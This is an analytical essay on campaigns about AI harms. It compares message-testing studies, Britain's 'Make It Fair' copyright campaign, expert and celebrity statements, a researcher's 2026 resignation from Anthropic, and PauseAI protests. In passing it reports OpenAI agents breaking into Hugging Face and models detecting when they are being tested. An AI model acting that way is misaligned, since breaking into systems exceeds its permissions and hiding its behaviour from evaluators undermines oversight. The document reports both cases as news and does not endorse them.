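The leading argument scores exactly 100, so the researchers probably set the scale by it, and the other scores show only how each argument did by comparison. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. With roughly a quarter of them signing a petition, the signing rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The difference between first and last is probably real, but the order of adjacent arguments in the middle may not be.

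The two studies agree on extinction but disagree on jobs. One reason is that Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment in their survey, so it could not beat jobs there. Another is that the studies used different measures. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about work but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Such a person could easily call a message about jobs the most compelling of four without signing anything.

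Some critics of extinction warnings say that these warnings distract the public from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 American and British participants. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, and then measured concern. Catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. People still worried more about present harms, as Neuroscience News reported in *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The experiments did not measure whether anyone would join a campaign.

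Two smaller studies also suggest that warnings can raise concern. Noah C. Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This was a pilot, and people who have just read an argument may overstate how much it changed their minds. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with short stories drafted in 2023 and suggests that risk stories work better when they are vivid and feature individual people.

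### Who paid

Funding matters in these studies because most of the people who test campaign messages also want to use them. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* describes the paper as a joint production of the three organisations. The researchers take extinction risk seriously, so they had little reason to want the extinction messages to fail, but they did have a strategy to defend, since they argue that campaigners should begin with everyday harms.

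Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, to test AI messages in Britain and the United States. It is unclear from the published bid who paid for the trial. The lab's funders over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund. Organisations that campaign on AI and data centres now get over a third of the Climate Emergency Fund's grants for 2026, and the lab's account of the trial appeared in an article that urges donors to support campaigns against data centres. Of the eleven arguments in the trial, the one about environmental harm did best. Random assignment limits how much researchers' hopes can affect a result, but a strong text on water use and a dull one on extinction would still skew it.

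Hoes and Gilardi have the least obvious stake. They are university researchers, and the European Research Council has funded Gilardi's group.

### Why worried people do nothing

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. And they engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an event that has never happened. The researchers concede that they inferred these reasons from other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

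Millions of people marched against nuclear weapons, which looks like a counterexample. The researchers reply that two cities had already been destroyed and that many campaigners in the 1950s and 1960s remembered the bombing of their own cities. That is plausible, but it weakens the first reason, because if fear of death made people tune out, it should have hurt the nuclear campaign too. The lack of any precedent is the more persuasive explanation.

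Blame also seems to matter. In the Social Change Lab trial, anger correlated most strongly with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab randomised the arguments, not the emotions, so angry people may simply be more willing to act in general. Still, people need someone to be angry with, and the word "theft" implies a culprit, while extinction messages mostly evoke fear.

Worried people also need a way to act on their concern. Opponents of a data centre can object to its planning application or water permit and ask a councillor to vote against it. Waging Nonviolence reported a Gallup finding that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent who would oppose a nuclear power plant. People who are afraid of superintelligence have no local meeting where they can object.

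Climate research has found a similar gap. In a study with 59,000 participants, messages about the dire effects of climate change raised people's willingness to share information on social media by 12 per cent, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). The same messages reduced support for tree planting and, among sceptics, for climate policy, so shares alone would have been a misleading measure of their success.

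Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people see each of two campaign messages. A message about extinction worries 40 per cent of them, and one in a hundred of the worried signs a petition, producing 4,000 signatures. A message about data centres worries 20 per cent, and one in twenty of those signs, producing 10,000. If the goal is signatures, the data-centre message is better. But if the goal is a frontier-risk law, it is better only if more than 40 per cent of its signers would also support mandatory testing of AI models, assuming that all the extinction signers would.

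No experiment has measured that share. Trippenbach and colleagues believe it could be high, and give chatbots and suicide as their example. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Rules prompted by such a case could include safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

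### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and attention to the subject surged. If extinction messages could not reach ordinary people, polls taken afterwards should have changed little.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. A Politico poll that month also found that a majority thought AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) seems to cover the same poll, and reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried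 about the impact of AI* described growing worry after a week of warnings.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument made in 2025, that much of the population may be unable to engage with the idea at all. It is weaker evidence that people will act, because these polls measure concern, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. In earlier surveys, Trippenbach and colleagues had already put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 per cent, but people asked at the time to name important problems still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. That ranking reflects what political scientists call salience, the attention the public pays to an issue, which affects politicians more than agreement does.

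Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks salience is still missing. He wrote in late November that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), he gives this as the reason for a list of things the public can do. His organisation would benefit from saying that the public needs to do more, but he is also conceding a weakness in his own side's position.

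People still worry more about nearer harms than about extinction. The Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found both optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs. In a May survey of over 4,500 people in Britain by King's College London researchers, seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses, and more than half expected widespread unemployment (Euronews, 2026).

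Concern has also risen among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The figures are now 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The change took three years, so the September resignation cannot explain all of it. In another poll that month, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

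Creative campaigners could appeal to both left and right because hardly anyone is in favour of theft. If extinction risk becomes a liberal concern, safety advocates will need another way to reach conservatives. Messages about weapons of mass destruction may be one, since in the 2025 message test they appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Both message tests in which extinction ranked last took place before the surge and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Repeating the Social Change Lab trial now, with the same arguments and a petition for each, would show whether extinction has moved up the ranking. Until then, the evidence suggests that extinction warnings can make most people worry, but nobody has shown that they can make many people act.

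### What an extinction campaign can copy

AI safety campaigns could most easily copy the creative industries' disclaimer that they don't oppose AI itself. CBS News found that Americans want AI development slowed, not stopped, so a campaign that praises medical research and asks for limits on the riskiest systems starts close to public opinion. But advocates who want to halt all frontier development are among the most active people in the movement, and they cannot honestly use this disclaimer.

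AI safety campaigners can also propose a remedy about as simple as "ask and pay": "Test it before you release it, and let someone independent check." In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But testing would not settle the complaint as payment does, because a model that passes its tests may still be dangerous, whereas paying a songwriter resolves most of the grievance.

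Safety advocates can name the same companies as culprits, but technology companies denied that training was theft, whereas several heads of AI companies often say that their products could be catastrophic. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is, so an advocate who repeats them may be helping with the advertising. The obvious response is to treat the warnings as admissions and ask why the companies are carrying on, which turns a prediction into an accusation against them.

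Economic figures are less useful to AI safety advocates than to creative campaigners, who could cite the size of an existing industry that employs voters. Safety advocates would have to multiply an enormous loss by a probability that experts disagree about widely, and the result would persuade only people who already accept that probability.

An extinction campaign mainly lacks a wrong that has already happened (the table's first row) and a victim people can picture (the third), because nobody has yet died of what it warns about. The Hugging Face break-in comes nearest to a known wrong, with a named company responsible, but the victim was another technology company. Families harmed by chatbots are far more sympathetic, but their cases concern products already on sale. A campaign that used those cases to win rules on future systems, without saying that was its aim, would be using the families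 dishonestly.

Advocates might do better to borrow the idea of permission, which underlies both slogans. Creators complained that companies had taken their work without asking. A company that believes its work carries some risk of killing everyone, and continues, is imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. That complaint is about the present, and it blames someone. It would also suit a public that already feels left out. In focus groups for Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." In a five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. The message tests compared harms with one another, so whether lack of consent would make people angry enough to act is still a guess.

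## Newspapers, celebrities and experts as messengers

Campaigners normally have to persuade journalists to cover their cause, but in Britain's copyright dispute the newspapers were campaigners themselves. Publishers usually own the copyright in their staff's articles, so the papers had the same grievance as authors and record labels, and could publicise it on their front pages.

Olson's free-rider problem was mild here. A publisher that gives up its cover for a day loses some advertising and perhaps some sales, but far less than an outside campaign would pay for the space. A paper acting alone would have seemed to be pleading for its own business, and would have left the day's news to its rivals. The News Media Association, the publishers' trade body, got nearly all the papers to print the campaign cover on the same morning.

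### The covers of 25 February 2025

Almost every national daily ran the "Make It Fair" cover on the last day of the government's consultation, according to *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition* (Maher, 2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette. A QR code led readers to the association's website, where they could write to their MP. Several publishers gave the campaign the advertising space on their websites, and the Independent, which has no print edition, gave it the home page. The Financial Times and the Racing Post were among the few to keep their own front pages. Weekly papers planned to join over the following week, according to InPublishing, and the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair Campaign Rally of Parliament* puts the total at hundreds of titles. Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'* described such cooperation between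 rival media groups as extremely unusual.

Each paper argued the case in terms its readers would recognise. The Sun compared opting out to leaving a note asking the Hatton Garden gang, who robbed a London vault in 2015, not to touch the gold. The Guardian complained that the promise of data centres had won ministers over. The Independent asked how the government would respond to a predatory threat to a car factory. The Times accepted that scraping data to help the NHS was a different matter, but objected to AI companies taking Sting's back catalogue. Because both left-wing and right-wing papers objected, ministers could hardly dismiss the criticism as partisan.

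The covers came too late to bring in many more consultation responses, so MPs were the more useful target. The House of Lords had already passed amendments by Baroness Kidron, a film director, that would make AI companies follow British copyright law wherever they were based, but the Commons had not yet voted on them. The Telegraph published an article by Kidron on the same day as the covers.

Musicians also made news that day with a silent album, *Is This What We Want?*, for which Newton-Rex had brought together Kate Bush, Damon Albarn, Annie Lennox and many others. It consists of twelve recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. The silence represented the future they feared, a music industry with nobody left working in it. New Statesman (2025) called the album a stunt, and RedShark News conceded that it might seem gimmicky. But it added famous musicians to a campaign whose front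 pages would otherwise have been mostly publishers talking about themselves.

### Newspapers reporting on their own cause

The editors were more open about their interest than most lobbyists are. The Daily Express's editor told readers that the cause was "designed to protect our industry and its readers", and the Daily Star's warned that his paper faced an uncertain future if the government did not back it. They still had a conflict of interest. Readers who distrust one newspaper's owner can usually check its account against a rival's, but on this subject the rivals had the same interest. The BBC, ITN, Sky and Channel 4 had also joined a collective submission against the opt-out, so most of Britain's large newsrooms belonged to organisations that had taken a side.

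Some publishers were already selling their work to AI companies. The Guardian's owner had announced a partnership with OpenAI earlier that month. Such deals were consistent with a campaign for permission and payment.

None of this makes the newspapers' argument false. Illustrators and novelists, who had no newspaper to protect, made the same objections to opting out. But the amount of coverage is a poor measure of public concern, because the publishers decided how much there would be.

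### What followed the covers

On 26 February the Commons culture and technology committees jointly urged the government not to introduce the exemption at that point (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. lawmakers back artists' protest against government plans*). Dinenage, the culture committee's chair, cited a "groundswell of concern" across the creative industries. The committees had been working on the subject before the newspaper covers appeared, so the covers may not have prompted the appeal. They had already invited Google and OpenAI to give evidence, and both had refused because the consultation was still open.

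The Guardian reported at the time, quoting an unnamed source, that the government might partly back down. The official line was that ministers would decide nothing until they had a practical plan. They formally dropped their preference more than a year later. By then they had also lost votes in the Lords and received consultation responses that were heavily against them, so it would be very hard to tell how much one morning's front pages contributed. The number of letters readers sent through the QR code, or polls taken before and after 25 February, would be better evidence than the order of events.

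### Famous people with something to lose

In May 2025 more than 400 artists and industry figures wrote to Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, objecting to giving their work away "at the behest of a handful of powerful overseas tech companies". Bloomberg's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025) reported the letter two days before a vote in the Lords. The signatories included Paul McCartney, Elton John, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the playwright Tom Stoppard, according to The Media Leader's *'Our work is not yours to give away'*.

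Fame got the letter into the news, but the signatories also had standing as people whom the policy would harm. An actor who speaks for a famine charity usually lends it only fame. McCartney wrote songs that AI companies want to copy, and he argued from that fact. RedShark News quoted him asking why the money shouldn't go to "the guy who sat down and wrote Yesterday". He did not need to understand machine learning to make that point, so an opponent could not refute it by explaining the technology.

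An opponent could reply that McCartney is too rich to be ruined by a copyright exception, and that the songwriters it might ruin are too obscure to get a letter into the papers. Music Week's *Dua Lipa, Elton John, Paul McCartney & more call on government* also lists the head of Universal Music Group and the British heads of Sony Music and Warner Music among the signatories, which makes it easier to portray the letter as the work of companies that own large catalogues. Both complaints are partly fair, though wealth also makes a star harder to frighten or buy off.

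Two days after the letter appeared, the Lords backed another Kidron amendment by 272 votes to 125, according to Fortune's *British government under fire from hundreds of artists* (2025). Like the letter, Kidron's speech used famous names, listing Harry Potter and Hugh Grant's voice among the things at stake. Maggie Jones, the digital minister, replied that too many obligations might make AI firms hesitate to operate in Britain. Peers had passed Kidron's earlier amendments before either the letter or the covers appeared, so we can infer little from the vote about the stars' influence.

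In a later letter, which Mick Jagger also signed, the stars accused the government of "shocking indifference to mass theft", according to Hot Press. McCartney then gave the silent album a "Bonus Track", which LexisNexis' *Paul McCartney to release silent AI protest song* described as nearly three minutes of an empty studio with a few clicks. Famous people can revive a story this way, although each new letter from the same people is less newsworthy than the last.

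### Expert statements on AI risk

AI safety advocates started with scientists as their messengers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers hoped a short text would make it easier. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

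Like the creative coalitions' principles, the sentence was short enough for rivals to sign together, but it proposed no law. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with people famous outside AI, including Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Hollywood figures had already written in support of a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

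A campaign about AI systems that do not exist yet needs experts, because the public cannot easily check its claims. The creative industries did not need scientists to establish that McCartney wrote his songs. Experts are much less persuasive when they disagree. Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes the possibility of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously. A minister who hears both can reasonably wait before acting.

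Celebrities cannot fill this gap as they did for copyright, because extinction would harm them no more than anyone else. Prince Harry, for example, brings fame but does not speak as someone especially affected.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 or 9 September 2026 (accounts differ), Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS (2026), and he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. Within days his post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his resignation with earlier ones, which had reached far fewer people.

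| Researcher | Employer | Date | Views of the resignation post | American opinion on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Pollsters hardly tracked it |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Turning from an even split to majority opposition |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | At least 71 per cent opposed one nearby |

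The argument had changed little, and Leike was far more senior. Lichtenberg argues that the public was readier to listen because it was already angry about data centres. Lambert also points to the attack on Hugging Face and a series of AI breakthroughs that summer. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

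Support from Coxon's colleagues was better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models behave as intended, backed Coxon publicly. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and wrote that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their agreement shows that the fear is real inside the company, though colleagues can share a mistake.

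### What an insider's warning is worth

Insiders can speak from firsthand knowledge. Coxon had worked with unreleased systems, and he described models detecting when people were testing them as an everyday part of his job. But he revealed no specific misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors and was worried about what racing would lead to. The headline called him a whistleblower, which suggests a more damaging disclosure than he made.

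Coxon also gave up his first shares in Anthropic, which employees receive after six months, because he had been there for only four. Such a sacrifice helps a listener judge whether someone is sincere, though a sincere person can still be wrong about extinction. A listener might start out thinking a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or to be promoting the company. If one in ten sincere researchers would give up shares to issue a warning, but only one in a hundred promoters would, seeing someone do it should raise the listener's odds of sincerity to ten to one. The rates are made up, and only the ratio between them matters.

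Critics attacked the warnings anyway. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a possible value of $2 trillion, and many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Some argued that the leading companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that only they could afford. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) contrasted this charge with its reporters' months of conversations with increasingly worried staff. The charge applies more to a chief executive than to Coxon, who no longer had a stake in Anthropic's valuation. It still applies to him in part, because he owned shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if his warning worked as advertising and lose value if it led to strict rules.

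Lambert made a different criticism. He thought Coxon was acting in good faith and condemned the personal attacks on him, but he considered many people at the leading companies out of touch, with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He also pointed out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups to spread the news. Lambert called this normal practice, and the "Make It Fair" covers took far more coordination. Readers expect a trade association to organise its members, but coordination can do more harm to an insider who resigns, whose credibility depends partly on seeming to act alone. Lambert has his own interest here, since he supports openly released models and fears that public alarm will lead to restrictions on them.

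### Attention without a vote

Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was already seeking a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited the resignation with drawing attention to AI safety and asked whether companies and governments could agree to act.

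Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, also described a surge in public attention, and said AI companies' chief executives had fuelled it by calling for a slowdown. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which has campaigned for such attention since 2023, but the polls taken that month support their claim of a surge. The executives' intervention makes it harder to say how much of the surge Coxon caused. It also made the companies' motives easy to question. Burke, in the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, asked what the companies stood to gain from their own warnings.

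The British covers probably reached far fewer people than Coxon did, but their readers could write to an MP about a plan ministers had already published and a bill the Commons was about to consider, whereas Coxon's readers had no such vote to write about.

Newspapers also have less reason to keep covering extinction risk than copyright. Publishers' own articles are at stake in copyright, which gives them a motive to continue after readers tire of the subject. A frightening story about extinction attracts readers whether or not any law follows, and newspapers will drop the subject when something else sells better.

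In October the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three initiatives to mobilise groups including creators and the music industry. Musicians can lend their fame to the cause, and many already distrust AI companies. But they would be speaking about extinction as worried citizens.

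## Letters, consultations and protests

Replies to a government consultation are harder for a minister to ignore than a newspaper cover, because English law requires a public body that consults people to consider their replies conscientiously. A court can strike down a decision if the body did not. The copyright consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, so creative organisations had ten weeks to get their supporters to reply.

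### How 11,500 replies arrived

Trade bodies and unions could write directly to people whose incomes were at stake. They sent out template letters and survey answers, so an illustrator, for example, did not have to work out what a text and data mining exception was. For the wider public, the collecting society PRS for Music and its coalition partners wrote a template email to MPs that senders could adapt with their own views, according to Moore (2025), in *Make It Fair*. Emails to MPs have no deadline, so the template remained useful after the consultation ended. London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity* reports that a year later Isabelle Doran, co-vice-chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance, was still telling freelance journalists to write to their MPs "as often as possible".

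The government's final count was 11,520 responses, about 10,100 of them submitted through an online form and the rest by email. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs called this an unusually high number in *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) and described a "well-coordinated campaign" by rightsholders. Ministers had promised that a person would read every response without help from AI, so the Intellectual Property Office had about 80 officials read them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) sets out what the online respondents wanted. The numbers in the last column are calculated from its percentages.

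| Preferred course | Share of 10,112 online responses | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence in every case | 88% | 8,900 |
| Leave the law as it stands | 7% | 710 |
| Exception with an opt-out (the ministers' preference) | 3% | 300 |
| Exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | 50 |
| No preference given | 1.5% | 150 |

Discounting template responses as copies of a few opinions would barely change the result. They made up just under a third of all responses, or at most about 3,800. Even if all 3,800 had come through the online form and chosen licensing, 81 per cent of the remaining online respondents would still have favoured it.

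A more serious problem is that respondents selected themselves. Photographers who had lost commissions had a good reason to reply, while people who mildly liked the idea of better British AI models had almost none. In the Association of Photographers' member surveys in 2025 and 2026, 58 per cent reported losing work to generative AI. The percentages also counted each response once, so a large AI developer carried no more weight than one songwriter. Officials acknowledged that the result partly reflected the large response from creators.

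The 88 per cent therefore reflects how many people the creative industries could organise and how strongly those people felt, not what share of the British public wanted licences in every case. But ministers who wanted to discount it would have had to find supporters of their own plan elsewhere, because only about 300 people had chosen it online.

### Petitions, letters and phone calls

Signing Edward Phelan's petition for a disclosure duty took far less effort. The petition had 10,463 signatures in late August 2026 and 14,048 when it closed on 29 October. That was more than the number of consultation responses, but only about a seventh of the signatures needed for a possible debate. The government replied 15 days after the petition qualified for a response.

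The Creators' Rights Alliance and the Society of Authors promoted the petition, according to downthetubes' *New UK petition calls for greater transparency on AI "training data"*. We Are Better Than This, a group of children's book illustrators, also sent people to it with a video voiced by the actor Miriam Margolyes. Even if every signatory belonged to one of the alliance's 21 member organisations, fewer than 3% of those organisations' members signed.

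An almost identical petition had failed the year before. Newton-Rex's *Require AI companies to publish their training data* (2025) collected 59 signatures in six months, according to an unofficial archive of petition data. He had organised the silent album only months earlier, so he knew how to reach people, but he may not have publicised the petition, and few people find one by chance.

By 1 July 2025, supporters of the Copyright Alliance had sent US policymakers more than 6,500 letters urging the Trump administration to protect copyright. The alliance represents over two million creators, so at most about one in 300 had written. Officials did not have to publish a count of the letters or a reply, and the administration's AI Action Plan, published three weeks later, took no position on copyright.

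The Australians who rang Melbourne radio that August, angry about the Productivity Commission's idea of an exception, gave officials even less to count. Ministers may still have learned something from the calls that they could not learn from the British figures. If no organisation had prompted the callers, the calls were better evidence of feeling outside the creative industries than several thousand template letters.

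### The London march of February 2026

AI safety advocates had no consultation to answer. PauseAI (2026), which campaigns for a global pause in frontier AI research until developers know how to build powerful systems safely, complained in a press release that Britain had produced "no new legislation, not even a consultation" on AI safety. The press release was about the group's march in London on 28 February, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta.

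PauseAI organised the march with a new group, Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of AI products already in use. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull the Plug with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. PauseAI asked the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause.

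Transformer put the turnout at about 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, considers even 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once (Miller, *One year of PauseAI UK*, 2026). The lowest figure is the safest, and even that is several times the turnout at PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

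Some marchers feared extinction, some talked about data centres and water, and an author or illustrator of picture books had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". This range of concerns helped draw a crowd, but it left officials with no single request to accept or refuse.

Marchers in San Francisco in July made a single demand, that every major AI lab's chief executive commit to pausing frontier development if all the other major labs credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined because of that demand and would have stayed away from a general march against AI. The demand is clever because no company would have to stop alone. But marchers don't elect chief executives, who have no duty to reply.

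### Protests since September

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI far more supporters than its own events had. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Volunteers quickly organised a protest outside Downing Street. One organiser, Laiba Rehman, told the magazine Huck that she had put her degree at the University of Leicester on hold to campaign (*The people fighting back against an AI future*).

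| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, outside Google DeepMind in London | 2 | Pause frontier development |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen | Pause frontier development |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak | Company heads should back a pause |
| 15 September 2026 | PauseAI, Downing Street | No reliable count | Stop development of the next generation of AI |
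| November 2026 | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | Ban recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | A formal moratorium on advanced AI |
| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds | Democratic control and regulation of AI |

The San Francisco protest took place on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* (2026). The figure of 1,000 is the least certain in the table because its source, Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), appeared on a small news site. The estimate of "hundreds" on 5 December is more reliable because Murden's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) gave the same estimate in Socialist Worker, which sympathised with the marchers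 and had no reason to undercount them.

Most of the new supporters have not yet marched. If 20,000 people signed up in September, at most one in twenty of them came to the November rally. On the day of the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. She was more likely reacting to a week of headlines than to the protest.

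Miller's hopes depend on continued growth. In one of his scenarios, PauseAI's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster, though he doesn't mean the seven months literally. Starting from 1,000 people, that would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. He expects a serious AI accident to speed up this growth, which is plausible, but a campaign cannot control when one happens.

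Smaller protests can sometimes be enough. *Go Mobilize*, an earlier study of protests against genetically modified crops, found that modest demonstrations got a lot of coverage and helped bring about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. Those campaigners had an advantage that AI protesters lack. Each new crop needed official approval before anyone could grow or sell it in the European Union, so governments could stop new crops by withholding approval, whereas no British minister has to approve a new AI model.

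### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres is probably the largest AI-related mobilisation at present, and much of it uses existing procedures. In England a council must publicise a planning application and normally allow at least 21 days for comments before its planning officers or councillors decide, so objectors know when to write and to whom. Neighbours do not need a national organisation to find one another, because they all learn about the same building from the planning notice.

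The best-known estimate of this opposition's effect in the United States is that it blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked, and companies may still build the $46 billion that was delayed. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, made the estimate and also counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. Opposition has probably grown since then, because American opinion has turned against data centres. In Britain, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centres on the weekend of PauseAI's February march. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists the expansion of data centres among its complaints, along with the "theft of copyright".

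These objections have limited value for frontier-risk policy. A council can refuse a building because of noise or its effect on the landscape, but it cannot require a company to test its models. A developer that loses in one county can apply in another. Blocking a British data centre would do little to slow the development of the systems that PauseAI fears most, because companies seem to train them abroad. American refusals could matter more if enough of them made computing power scarce, but that would slow AI in general without making any particular system safer.

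### What frontier-risk campaigns could obtain

In 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* listed five things that movements need: grievances, a trigger event, leaders, resources and political opportunities. AI had not yet had its trigger event. It has since had two, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, but neither came with a decision that campaigners could influence. The creators' trigger event was the government's proposal itself, which came with a closing date, responsible ministers and a form to fill in.

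The creators' groups also had many members to alert, an advantage that frontier-risk campaigns will find hardest to match. The Creators' Rights Alliance has about 770 members for each of Britain's 650 constituencies. In early 2026 Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had perhaps 100 reliable participants nationwide, with about 20 people doing regular work behind the scenes. He would like 20 volunteers in every constituency to email their MP and ask for meetings, which would take 13,000 people. There might be enough September sign-ups to fill those places, but signing up online is a much smaller commitment than visiting an MP.

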